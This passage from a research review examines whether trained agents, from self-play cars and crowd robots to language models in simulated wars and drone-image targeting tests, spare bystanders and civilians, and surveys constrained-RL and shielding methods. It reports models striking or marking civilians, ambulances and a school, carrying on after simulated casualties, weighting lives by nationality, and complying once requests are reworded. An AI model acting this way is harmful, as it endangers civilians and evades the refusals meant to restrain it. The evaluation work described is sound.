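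*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes a test of a similar method on a map of Tartu, the Estonian city where the researchers hope to deploy it. On one set of routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, their two models scored about 30 out of 100, against 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's and had at most 630 years of driving experience, so this doesn't refute the Gigaflow result. The better model's collision record with pedestrians was fairly good, since it hit only one across three CARLA benchmarks, and that pedestrian had appeared on the road just in front of the car.

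More worryingly, in about 16% of the 110 red-light violations inspected, the car swung into the oncoming lane and drove around the stop line. Cars lost reward for crossing a stop line at a red light, but each line covered only the lane entering the junction. Most of the other violations happened because CARLA defines a violation differently from the training simulator.

The researchers also built 64 tests at pedestrian crossings. The car stopped in 39% of the tests where a person was waiting at the roadside. When the person was already walking across, it stopped in 14%, passed behind them in 71% and cut in front of them in 15%. The reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians. The pedestrians in training also followed fixed paths, so the car could learn that someone walking will keep walking. A real pedestrian who notices a car approaching may stop or step back into its way.

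### When people do not make room

The simulated pedestrians used in training often avoid collisions themselves. The six in *SPLC* follow ORCA, so a robot trained among them may learn to rely on them to do some of the avoiding, like the agent that always went straight in Reddi and Vinnicombe's experiment. A real pedestrian looking at a phone will not move out of the robot's way.

Sisask and colleagues found evidence that one careful driver can't make up for a careless one. Each car in their simulation had a collision penalty with a random weight between 0 and 1. Cars with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs would include one. The other car's weight made little difference. Part of the excess may be because only cars with a weight below 0.5 could drive on after a crash and hit something else.

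Agents that train together can also develop their own customs. In 63 tests, Sisask and colleagues had one car approach a junction on the main road while another approached from a side road with a stop line. No cars collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one test. This custom works among copies of the same policy, but human drivers on the main road expect to go first.

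*SPACeR* (2025) identifies this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Adding human driving data can help. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports how often trained driving agents caused collisions with cars that followed a standard traffic model. For agents trained on 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human data reduced the rate from 28.9% to 16.8%, though adding three hours reduced it only to 21.8%. Agents trained on 10,000 maps with no human data had a rate of 3.2%, so more varied training helped more than adding a little human data to 100 maps.

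In some tests, pedestrians don't react to the robot. In nuPlan, for example, they follow paths recorded from real people, whatever the car does. *HiCrowd* (2026) includes a test in which simulated pedestrians do react to the robot, using ORCA. Tests with replayed pedestrians can overstate a robot's danger, because most real people would step aside, and tests with pedestrians who always cooperate can understate it. Running the same robot in both kinds of test would give a rough measure of how much of its safety depends on people avoiding it.

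Cusumano-Towner and colleagues consider unresponsive people a limitation of the benchmarks. They attribute 20% of the violations in CARLA to pedestrians and cyclists who darted into the road and did not react when the car tried to avoid them. In their view, preventing these collisions would require drastic overfitting to that scenario. This is a fair defence of the driver, but a child chasing a ball may behave the same way.

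### An opponent in the crowd

The crowd and traffic studies give good reason to think that a penalty can also teach an agent to avoid bystanders in conflict, provided the simulator includes bystanders. They also show that the training crowd should be at least as dense and varied as the real one. The agents' low collision rates are much less likely to carry over to conflict, because nearly everyone in these studies wants to avoid a collision, while an opponent may want to cause one.

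An opponent can stop a cautious robot just by crowding it until it freezes. To make the robot injure a bystander, an opponent could appear to make room and then block its path at the last moment. Trautman's robot corrects its prediction when a person fails to yield, but it needs time and space. Gigaflow's erratic drivers provide some preparation, but they brake at random, and an opponent would brake when it would do the most damage. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) shows that developers can tune self-play agents to a chosen collision rate to simulate dangerous traffic. Training the robot against an agent rewarded when the robot hits a bystander would be a harder test.

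Harming a bystander could also bring larger advantages in conflict than in a crowd. A delivery robot that knocks somebody over saves a few seconds at most, so a modest penalty can be enough to prevent it. None of these studies tested a penalty against the larger advantages possible in conflict.

Crowd robots also have an easier recognition task than combat agents, because they have to avoid everybody. The cars in Sisask and colleagues' study received no labels distinguishing pedestrians from vehicles and could infer the difference only from features such as size and speed. A combat agent can't avoid everybody, so even if it learned to spare bystanders, it could still harm those it misidentified.

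## How do language-model agents treat civilians in simulated conflict?

In simulated wars, language-model agents sometimes attack civilian targets without being ordered to, though far less often than an agent choosing at random would. When researchers asked newer models to mark military targets in pictures of a battlefield, many agreed, and some also marked civilians and ambulances. The robots and cars in the crowd studies had trained among the people they had to avoid, but the conflict studies used existing language models without training them on the conflicts they faced. The results therefore can't show that the models were ever rewarded for harming civilians.

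### Ninety simulated air wars

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1, because all three companies had contracts with the US Department of Defense. Each simulation put six unnamed countries in an air conflict, with one model controlling all six. On each of 14 turns, the model chose three actions for each country from a list of 30 and wrote down the reasoning. The next turn began with a summary of every country's choices. Each model played 30 simulations.

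Half of the 30 actions are attacks. Five are on military targets, such as an airbase, and five are on dual-use targets, such as a power station, that serve both civilians and armed forces. The other five are on civilian targets: a commercial airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city.

The *civilian target rate* is the average number of strikes on civilian targets per simulation, summed over all six countries. If 30 simulations contain 45 such strikes, the rate is 1.5. The *dual-use target rate* is the same average for dual-use targets. Both rates are average counts, not percentages of all strikes.

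Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target a *simulated non-combatant casualty value*, an estimate of how many civilians a strike on it would kill. He calculated each value by averaging the civilian deaths in three real attacks on similar targets from the past ten years. A bridge has a value of 5 and a railway station 30, while the civilian targets range from 64 for the airport to 221 for the residential city. The idea comes from US military practice, in which a strike expected to kill more than a set number of civilians needs approval from a higher authority. In Iraq in 2003 that number was reportedly 30, less than half the value of any of Drinkall's civilian targets.

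| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation | Simulations with any civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Average casualty value, turns 1–4 | Average casualty value, turns 10–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | about two-thirds | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about one-third | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | about one-sixth | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

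LLaMA-3.1 attacked civilian targets almost four times as often as Gemini-2.5. This was the only difference in the civilian target rate that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-4o's rate did not differ significantly from either of the others.

Drinkall compares the models only with one another, so the table doesn't show whether LLaMA-3.1's 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation is a lot. Random play gives a rough baseline. Six countries choosing three actions on each of 14 turns make 252 choices, and a sixth of the available actions are strikes on civilian targets, so random play would produce 42 such strikes per simulation, about twelve times as many as LLaMA-3.1 made. Even if each country took only one action per turn, random play would produce 14. Random play would also hit dual-use and civilian targets equally often, whereas LLaMA-3.1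 chose dual-use targets five times as often as civilian ones, and Gemini-2.5 sixteen times as often. The models therefore treated hospitals very differently from bridges, but they had no firm rule against bombing hospitals.

### Strikes that come in clusters

Gemini-2.5 carried out 27 civilian strikes across 30 simulations (0.90 per simulation), all of them in about five simulations. If the strikes had been scattered at random, about 18 simulations would have had at least one.

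By the same calculation, the three models averaged similar numbers of civilian strikes in simulations that had any. LLaMA-3.1 averaged about 5.2, GPT-4o about 4.5 and Gemini-2.5 about 5.4. The models differed mainly in how often attacks on civilians began.

Retaliation could explain why attacks on civilians cluster. All six countries read a summary of the last turn, so one attack on a city may prompt others. A country might also repeat its own earlier actions. Researchers could test this by having a model control one country while the other five follow scripts that never attack civilians. If the clusters disappeared, retaliation would be the likelier cause. The result would matter for a model used as a military adviser, because one that attacks civilians only after an enemy does needs a different fix from one that attacks them first. The law permits neither, since one side's breach doesn't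 release the other from its duties.

Using the same model for every country also makes the comparison between models harder to interpret. LLaMA-3.1 faced five copies of itself, so a small difference in its tendency to strike first could have grown into a large difference in the totals.

### More harm in later turns

The average casualty value of a strike on a dual-use or civilian target rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 20.5 in the middle five and 27.7 in the last five. All three models had a higher average at the end than at the start, although LLaMA-3.1's dipped slightly in the middle. Strikes on civilian targets also became more frequent.

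A small change in the choice of targets can produce a rise this large. The five dual-use targets have an average value of 14, and the hospital has a value of 210. If about six in a hundred strikes moved from an average dual-use target to the hospital, the average value per strike would go up by about 11 points, which is the rise Drinkall found. A test that stopped after four turns would have missed most of the rise, much as a short test of the apple-harvesting agents would have made them look peaceful.

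Average expected deaths per strike is an imperfect measure of harm because it can fall while total deaths rise. If a model bombs the residential city once, the average is 221. If it also bombs ten bridges, expected deaths rise to 271, but the average falls to about 25. A total per simulation would avoid this problem. It would also show a wider gap between the models, with roughly 590 expected deaths for LLaMA-3.1 and 280 for Gemini-2.5, if their overall averages of 28.4 and 17.6 apply to every strike. These totals are sums of assumed values and don't predict what would happen in a war. Drinkall warns that the values ignore the time of day, any warning given and how many people were nearby.

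Some of the strikes counted as civilian might also have been lawful in a real war. An airport can become a military objective if it contributes to the fighting and attacking it offers a definite advantage, but a strike on an airport counts the same as one on a refugee camp. It is hard to imagine circumstances that would excuse bombing the camp. Drinkall notes that only people can break the law of war, and treats the rate of civilian strikes as a sign of what a model might recommend to a commander.

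He also suspects that the menu encouraged aggression, since 15 of the 30 actions are attacks. The survival simulation had a similar problem, because killing was one of a few ways it offered the language models to get food. A version with a single civilian target among 30 actions would show how much the menu contributed. The developers have since replaced all three models, so the rates don't apply to current models, but the method could be applied to them.

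### Where the war is and who the civilians are

Drinkall set ten of each model's simulations in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East, and changed nothing else. The region made no detectable difference to strikes on civilian targets, but it did affect dual-use strikes. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini-2.5 made 82% more of them in the Middle East and 56% more in Eastern Europe, and LLaMA-3.1 made 48% more in Eastern Europe.

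Such differences could reflect prejudice about whose infrastructure matters, or they could arise because bridges and railway stations are less obvious targets in a war at sea. With only ten simulations per model in each region, the study could also have missed a moderate effect on civilian strikes.

Drinkall hid the countries' names, which may have removed a larger effect. *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) describes an informal test in which a model leads a country at war. An enemy missile battery in a crowded district is about to kill 1,000 of that country's civilians, and the only way to stop it is a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in none of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were American, 3 when they were Israeli, 13 when they were French, 21 when they came from a fictional country, 26 when they were Russian,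 and 27 when they were Chinese or Iranian.

The military facts were identical each time, and the rule of proportionality weighs civilian harm against military advantage regardless of nationality. Misreading the scene therefore can't explain why the model's decisions varied with nationality, and nobody told it to favour anyone. This is probably the clearest sign in these tests of a learned preference about whom to spare. But it comes from one author's blog and one scenario, and Fitoussi reports that it didn't appear in Claude Opus 5.5 and was weaker in Claude Haiku 5.5. The GPT, Grok, Mistral and Kimi models struck most of the time whatever the nationality. Finding a preference in one model therefore doesn't show that other models have it, even those from the same developer.

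### Escalation is a separate question

Drinkall adapted his simulation from a better-known 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, which measured how far models escalate a conflict. Salon's *Does AI want to nuke us?* (2024) lists the five models as GPT-4, GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Base, Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-Chat. Each took charge of a fictional country. Most escalated, even in scenarios that began without a conflict, and some launched nuclear weapons. None showed a statistically significant de-escalation in any of the three scenarios.

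Semafor's *AI models consistently favor using nuclear weapons in war games* (2024) quotes one model's reason for a nuclear attack: "We have it! Let's use it." Salon attributes the remark to GPT-4-Base and says all five models were base models, meaning models without the later training that makes a chatbot, but only one model on its list is. A base model continues text in whatever way seems likely, and another explanation in the study, given for opening peace talks, recited the opening crawl of *Star Wars*. Such an answer is poor evidence of what a chatbot or a military system would do.

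Escalation and harm to civilians don't always occur together. Sinking an enemy fleet escalates a conflict sharply without hitting civilians, while shelling a refugee camp during a ceasefire negotiation may barely change the level of the conflict. A nuclear attack on a city both escalates the conflict and harms civilians. Even if a model tends to avoid war, its escalation score alone therefore can't show whether it tries to spare civilians once fighting has started.

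### Marking targets in pictures

Drinkall's simulations named the targets, so an agent didn't have to recognise a hospital. A later study, *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), reports three tests in which models look at images without this help. Vals AI, a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, published the study on 17 November. The company's researchers Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov tested 14 models from eight developers.

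The first test uses a three-dimensional scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers, armoured vehicles, medics, ambulances, journalists and villagers. Each model sees images of the scene from almost 200 viewpoints, as three kinds of drone would see it, and is asked to mark the military targets. The second test is a longer survey in which a model reports whether people are visible in drone images. Each time it reports people, a simulated strike follows and the model sees the result. The third test uses real satellite images of Minab, in southern Iran, where a US strike in February 2026 hit a school beside a military complex.

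In the first test, most models did as asked. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports the share of responses in which a model marked at least one target after a plain request. The share was 79% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 78% for both DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small. Among Anthropic's models, it was 73% for Claude Fable 5.2, 71% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's models usually refused or returned an empty list, and the share for GPT-6 Astra was 6%, according to *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026), from the Russian technology outlet CNews.

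These percentages measure how often a model takes part, not how much it harms civilians. A model that marks one tank in every image and nothing else scores 100%, although it endangers no civilian directly. A model that refuses nine images out of ten but marks every villager in the tenth scores only 10%.

To measure the danger to civilians, researchers would have to count how many soldiers and civilians each model marked. Suppose the images show 50 soldiers and 100 civilians, and a model marks 40 soldiers and 10 civilians. It has marked 10% of the civilians, and 20% of its marks are on civilians. Both percentages matter, and the second rises with the number of civilians in the images even if the model's error rate stays the same, as with false alarms in a crowd.

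Vals AI reports that models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or incapacitated. NDTV reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked 14 civilians in one scene. These examples show that such errors happen, but examples chosen for publication may be worse than average, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate.

The wording of the request may have caused some of the errors. Surrendering soldiers and army medics are military figures in the everyday sense, but both are protected from attack. A model that takes "military target" to mean anything belonging to an army would mark them even if it identified them correctly, but that misreading would not explain marking a villager.

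### The school in Minab

In the satellite test, each model answered 32 times. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that, on plain requests, Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 answers (69%), while OpenAI's three models never did. Models from other companies marked it at most about half as often as Opus 5.5.

Chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of 22 to 0. If a model's true rate of marking the school were above about 9%, it would have less than a 5% chance of never marking it in 32 attempts. But all 32 attempts concern the same small area, so they give a fairly precise estimate for one school and little information about schools elsewhere. A school next to a military compound is a hard case, and a mistake there is especially likely to be fatal.

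OpenAI's zero is also little evidence that its model can recognise civilian buildings. A model that mostly declines to mark targets will rarely mark a school, even if it can't tell a school from a barracks. Refusing is better for the people inside than marking the school, but a model that can't make that distinction offers them no protection if somebody gets it to answer. Across the tests, models that had mostly refused complied more often when requests were reworded, sometimes much more often.

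Vals AI found that models marked a school. They may have taken it for a military building, or they may have marked everything near the compound without much regard for its purpose, so the word "misidentify" in the headline overstates the finding. Vals AI says it didn't evaluate the accuracy of targeting, compliance with the law of war or performance in real military systems.

Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the model the same satellite image and asking what each building is probably used for, without mentioning targets. If the model described the school as barracks, it would have misread the image. If it called the building a school and still marked it when asked for targets, better recognition wouldn't help. Researchers could also label the school on the image and repeat the original request.

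### Changes from one version to the next

Newer models weren't consistently more or less willing than older ones. In the satellite test, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the figure for Grok, the model family from Elon Musk's company xAI, fell from 44% to 13%. (No whole number of responses out of 32 comes to 92%, so these percentages probably cover more trials than the count for the school.)

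Part of the rise in Claude's figure could come from better image recognition, since a model that recognizes more in an image has more to mark. The fall in Grok's figure is hard to explain this way unless its image recognition got worse. The opposite trends suggest that developers' training choices affect how readily a model takes part in targeting, and that a new version can be less restrained than the last. Like the other percentages, these figures don't measure how often either model marked civilians.

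Jaff and Ozerov link the change in Claude to a new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave. They say the earlier version stressed peacefulness and the new one doesn't. NDTV reports that an Anthropic spokesperson didn't directly address this.

Their explanation is a conjecture. The timing fits, but much else presumably changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5, including the training data and the models' abilities. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also marked drone targets about half as often as Opus 5.5, although Anthropic presumably trained both under the new constitution. To test the explanation properly, researchers would need to train two otherwise identical models, one on each version of the constitution, and show them the same images.

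### What the developers replied

Anthropic told reporters that the examples were "very clearly" against its rules and that it bans users it finds doing this. According to NDTV, its spokesperson said the tests measure Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in any real military operation. The company also said today's most advanced AI isn't reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that it had been working on further safeguards before the report. In a separate statement, it called the outcomes "not acceptable".

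OpenAI said its rules forbid people to use its public models to help commit violence, or for national security work it has not approved, and that the tested scenarios fall under this ban. It said it detects misuse and suspends accounts, and is developing more safeguards against misuse involving drones. Google said it prohibits using its systems for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

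Anthropic's point about competence is fair, and Vals AI makes a similar one about its own results. But all three companies cite rules for users, and the tests measured what the models do when a user breaks those rules. Companies can suspend an account for misuse only after somebody notices it. No automatic filter blocked any of the requests in the study, so the only barrier was the model's refusal.

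This is a little surprising in Anthropic's case. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) had mentioned new classifiers, programs that screen requests, to block misuse for surveillance and weapons development. These may have been designed to detect other things, such as attempts to write weapons software. A request to mark objects in a picture resembles many harmless ones, and a filter strict enough to block it could also block a request to count lorries in a car park.

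### Skill, legal knowledge and conduct

Unlike the Vals study, Anthropic's September evaluations measure how good models are at military and intelligence tasks. In one, a model estimates where a photograph was taken. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres over 6,000 photographs, compared with 151 kilometres for the best human players in a similar game. In another, a model writes software to steer a simulated drone to a vehicle and is scored on the share of launches that hit.

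The drone test begins after someone else has chosen the target vehicle, so it can't show whether a model would pick a civilian one. The combat simulations in which harm to outsiders doesn't affect the score have the same gap. In the drone test, Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80% of launches, but no model could reliably hit the right vehicle when there were decoys around it. A street full of ordinary cars might confuse such software in much the same way, and a miss there could kill someone.

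Greater skill can either protect or endanger civilians. A more accurate drone hits fewer people by mistake, and a model that reads images better could tell a school from a barracks, but the same abilities make a careless or malicious operator more effective. An evaluation that reports only hits can't show which effect would be larger.

A model that can state the laws of war and refuses unlawful orders could still choose to bomb a hospital. A quiz could test whether a model can state that wounded soldiers are protected. Drinkall describes a 2025 study in which Mavi and colleagues gave models plainly unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused. He argues that refusing such orders may not be enough, because much of the risk lies in choices that no order makes explicit. In his simulations, nobody told the countries to bomb a hospital, so there was no unlawful order to refuse.

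In the second Vals test, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the presence of six people, two of them small children, and a simulated strike followed each report. It then wrote, "I won't keep doing that, and I'm troubled that I didn't stop sooner." The statement needn't reflect any feeling, but it shows that the model could connect its answers with the deaths. It did so only after several strikes.

### Disposition, misreading or obedience

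A learned disposition to harm or spare civilians should persist when the scene and the wording change, so a refusal that gives way to different wording isn't a firm disposition to protect anyone. Drinkall's simulations provide some evidence of persistent dispositions. LLaMA-3.1 had the highest overall rate of civilian strikes and Gemini-2.5 the lowest, with no detectable effect of region. Every target was named and the models had no orders, so neither misreading nor orders can explain the difference. Claude Sonnet 5.5's sensitivity to nationality is also a disposition, but a narrow one.

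These results fit weak restraint better than a learned aim of harming civilians. The models in Drinkall's simulations chose civilian targets much less often than chance would predict, while such an aim would have made them do so more often. Their restraint is weak because it gives way as a war goes on or when a model imitates the other side. In Gathering, agents gained apples by firing on rivals and attacked less when that advantage shrank. Nobody has shown a comparable reward in the training of these language models.

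In the Vals tests, models marked targets because someone asked them to. The request was for military targets, so obedience doesn't explain why they also marked ambulances and villagers. Those marks must come from misreading the images, too broad an idea of what counts as military, or carelessness about whether a target is military. The researchers built the drone scenes and know who every figure is, so they could label the figures and see which errors remain.

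The survey test is different because a model can cause harm there without making any mistake. It truthfully answers that people are visible, and a strike follows because someone has connected the answer to a weapon. Unless the model knows of this connection in advance, its first report is innocent, so only what it does after seeing the first casualties is informative. Most models carried on. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, correctly noted in its written reasoning that an image looked like a scene with casualties, and then chose the next place to search.

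Better recognition would therefore help in only one of the two tests. A model that could reliably tell a medic from a rifleman would leave the medic unmarked when asked to mark military targets. But if asked only whether anyone is there, it would correctly report the medic's presence, and the strike would follow.

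## Which training choices make agents spare bystanders?

Tests of finished language models can't show which training choice made one more restrained than another. Experiments with smaller agents can, because researchers change one choice and keep the rest the same. In several, changing one choice greatly reduced harm. But none included both an armed opponent and civilians, and most of the agents learned to avoid obstacles, hazard zones or one another.

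### Setting a limit instead of a price

With a fixed cost weight, the designer has to guess how many points an injury should cost, and the right number depends on what the agent gains by acting, as it did in the square. In constrained training, the designer chooses the acceptable result instead:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected harm ≤ d,

where d is the average harm allowed per episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. The training software then finds the cost weight itself. After each batch of episodes, it measures the average harm and updates

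λ ← max(0, λ + η(harm − d)),

where η sets the size of the adjustment. When harm is above the limit, λ rises and each injury costs the agent more. When harm is below the limit, λ falls, though never below zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of breaking the constraint.

Suppose acting at once in the square would harm three people on average. The agent gains 20 points by acting, so it waits only if λ is above 20/3 (about 6.7). With d at 0.1, η at 10 and λ starting at 0, the agent acts, harms three people per episode, and λ jumps to 29. The agent then waits, and λ drops by 1 after each batch. After 23 batches λ is down to 6, so the agent acts again and λ jumps to 35. From then on, it acts in one batch out of every 30. Its average harm is exactly 0.1, as the designer asked, but each batch has either three people harmed per episode or none. If the developer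 stopped training at a batch in which the agent acts, they would deploy the harmful version.

Real policies usually change more gradually than this, but *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such instability a broadly recognised challenge. One remedy dampens the swings by also adjusting λ according to how far harm currently is from the limit and how fast it is changing. Another sets a separate λ for each state, so that a risk of injury could be penalised more heavily beside a crowd than in an empty field. However, the neural network that sets these values can make the swings worse and can wrongly penalise safe places near dangerous ones.

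If training converges, the agent's average harm in the simulator should be at or below d. This does not apply to harm during training or in environments unlike the simulator.

### Rare disasters

A limit of 0.1 people harmed per episode on average allows an agent to harm one person in every tenth episode. It also allows an agent to harm nobody in 999 episodes and 100 people in the thousandth, though most people would consider that agent far more dangerous.

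Researchers therefore sometimes limit the average harm in only the worst episodes, a measure called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The result depends heavily on how many episodes the designer counts as the worst. Over 1,000 episodes, the worst 10% contain 100 injuries for each agent, so both average one injury per episode. In the worst 1%, the first agent averages one injury and the second averages ten. In the worst 0.1%, the first averages one and the second averages 100. A CVaR limit therefore catches a disaster reliably only if the chosen share of episodes is about as rare as the disaster.

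A different rule limits the chance that harm in an episode exceeds some level. If the rule allows more than five injuries in at most 2% of episodes, the second agent passes easily, because its disasters happen in only 0.1% of episodes. The rule doesn't limit how many injuries those disasters cause.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, enforce a rule of this kind with a deliberately cautious estimate. They use Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean harm μ and its variance σ²:

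chance that harm reaches ℓ ≤ σ² / (σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

With ℓ set to 5, the estimate for the first agent is about 0.4%, so it passes. For the second agent, the variance is about 10 and the estimate is 29%, so it fails. That estimate is nearly 300 times the true chance, but the exaggeration is useful here because the variance, and therefore the estimate, grows with the size of the disaster. The software still has to observe the disaster to measure that variance, and a batch of 100 episodes will miss a one-in-1,000 event about 90% of the time.

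Tangri and Calliess compared training methods under a rule that at most 2% of episodes may exceed a cost limit. In PointGoal, a simulated robot heads for a target while avoiding hazardous areas. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small frozen lake, and each visit to an icy tile adds 1 to its cost. Each method had 30 training runs, and the figures are averages over the second half of training.

| Training method | PointGoal: episodes over the limit | PointGoal: reward | IcyLake: episodes over the limit | IcyLake: reward |
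|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 51.2% | 69.0 | 30.8% | 1.00 |
| Cap enforced by counting bad episodes | 6.0% | 12.1 | 4.1% | 0.96 |
| CVaR limit enforced through λ | 4.5% | 7.3 | 35.4% | 1.00 |
| CVaR limit enforced by restricting each update | 1.5% | 6.4 | 2.0% | 0.93 |
| Cantelli estimate | 1.1% | 4.0 | 1.6% | 0.67 |

The Cantelli method was the safest in both tasks, but in PointGoal it lost 94% of the reward. In IcyLake, the better CVaR method kept 93% of the reward and stayed within the limit on average. However, only 53% of its training runs stayed within the limit, compared with 87% for the Cantelli method. The other CVaR method exceeded the limit in IcyLake more often than an agent with no constraint, so a developer can't assume that a constraint works just because it is in the training code.

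In another experiment, a safety constraint improved performance. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, trained a robot to cross a ten-metre arena containing eight cylinders. They limited the number of steps it spent within half a metre of an obstacle in the worst 10% of episodes. The robot collided in 1.7% of tests and reached its goal in 98.3%. When trained with the same learning algorithm but no constraint, it collided in 15.0% and reached its goal in 76.7%.

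A collision ended the episode, so the robot had nothing to gain from taking risks. An agent in conflict may well gain by acting dangerously, as the agent in the square does, so the loss of reward in PointGoal is the more relevant warning. He and colleagues' results are also mixed on whether limiting the worst cases is better than limiting average cost. The robot collided in 36.0% and 4.0% of tests with two methods that limited average cost, and in 12.0% and 24.0% with two other CVaR methods. The best method's collision rate rose to 8.0% in 500 trials on a physical robot, with obstacles that never moved.

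*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests that a CVaR limit, which constrains the average outcome across the worst episodes, can make a robot robust to adversarial disturbances. This holds only for disturbances that occur in training. If an opponent starts herding people into the agent's path after deployment, the worst training episodes don't include that tactic.

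He and colleagues also checked their policies after training. For each position on a recorded path, they calculated the range of actions the network might choose if its sensor readings were slightly wrong, then simulated a sample of those actions to see whether any led to a collision. The method with the lowest average cost had smaller safety margins than their own method, a risk that the average did not show. But the check covers only small measurement errors, such as a wall that seems a little further away than it is, and not errors such as mistaking a civilian for a fighter. It is also practical only for small networks.

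### Blocking dangerous actions

A shield checks each action the agent proposes and blocks those it rates as too dangerous, however much reward they would earn. In the text games, agents under this kind of ban showed about a tenth as much immoral behaviour as agents that only had a penalty for it deducted from their reward.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an earlier, military version of this idea in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). His "ethical governor" is a component between a robot's decision-making software and its weapons. It permits lethal force only if the mission's rules require it and no rule from the law of war forbids it. It also estimates harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or firing position that would reduce that harm. In one simulated demonstration, based on an incident in Afghanistan, the governor withheld fire from fighters gathered in a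 cemetery, which it could do only because it had information identifying the place as a cemetery.

Shields for learned agents depend on information in the same way. A shield that blocks the messenger robot from stepping into an occupied space needs data on where people are. If the agent carries a weapon and may fire at some people, the shield also needs data on who they are. A shield that relies on the same faulty camera as the agent will not block the mistakes that camera causes.

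*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that allows for recognition errors. The agent's recognition system reports a set of possible situations instead of its single best guess, and the set contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every situation in the set. If the set for a figure in a doorway contains both "fighter" and "child", the shield would block a shot.

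In tests on a simulated taxiing aircraft that had to stay near the centre line, the new shield generally reduced the chance of leaving the safe area, compared with an ordinary shield that trusted the system's best guess. But raising the required probability enlarged the sets of possible situations the shield had to consider, so more often no action was safe in all of them. The aircraft then got stuck, and at the stricter settings it completed its task less often than with the ordinary shield. An aircraft on a taxiway can usually stop and call for help, but a drone in flight needs a fallback that is safe for the people below.

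*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) describes a shield that uses past and current observations to block actions that are not likely enough to be safe. The shield keeps a range of probabilities for each situation because data on how often the recognition system makes mistakes are limited. In the paper's worked example, an action is safe in only one of two situations, and the probability of that situation is between 54% and 87%. The shield uses the lower figure, so it blocks the action if the designer requires a 60% probability of safety.

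The resulting guarantee weakens quickly over time. If each permitted action is at least 95% likely to be safe, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. This is a lower bound, so the actual chance may be much higher. The bound also requires the real error rates to fall within the ranges estimated from the data, and an opponent who dresses fighters as civilians deliberately changes those rates.

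Shields also take a lot of computation. The strictest method Scarbro and Mangal tested was practical in tasks with 16 and 50 possible states, but not in those with 82 and 344. Ten people on a seven-by-seven grid can stand in about 8 × 10¹⁶ arrangements if several may share a square. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) reduce the computation by building a shield in parts. They report that agents stayed safe in environments about 100 times larger than other model-based methods could handle. A shield for a crowd could also leave out people who are out of reach, but it would still need major simplifications.

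Scarbro and colleagues note that developers can use a shield during training and discard it afterwards. This seems unwise when bystanders are at risk. An agent whose shield blocked every harmful action has never lost reward for harming anyone, so it may have learned no reason to avoid harm once the shield is gone.

### Counting what happens to others

A designer who can't list every kind of harm in advance can penalise changes to the surroundings in general. In one common form, the agent's reward becomes

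reward − β × (difference between the current state and a baseline),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline may be the starting state, or the state that would have resulted had the agent done nothing. As Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, explain, one version measures the difference by how many states the agent can no longer reach. Breaking a vase counts against it, since no later action makes the vase whole. Another version, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, which researchers can choose at random.

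Both measures concern the agent's own abilities. A drone that injures someone can still fly and photograph as well as before, so a penalty on changes in those abilities could miss the injury. A penalty for making states unreachable would include it, but only if the simulator records injuries. Conflict also makes the baseline harder to choose. If the opponent injures ten people while the agent does nothing, comparing the outcome with the starting state would penalize the agent for all ten injuries.

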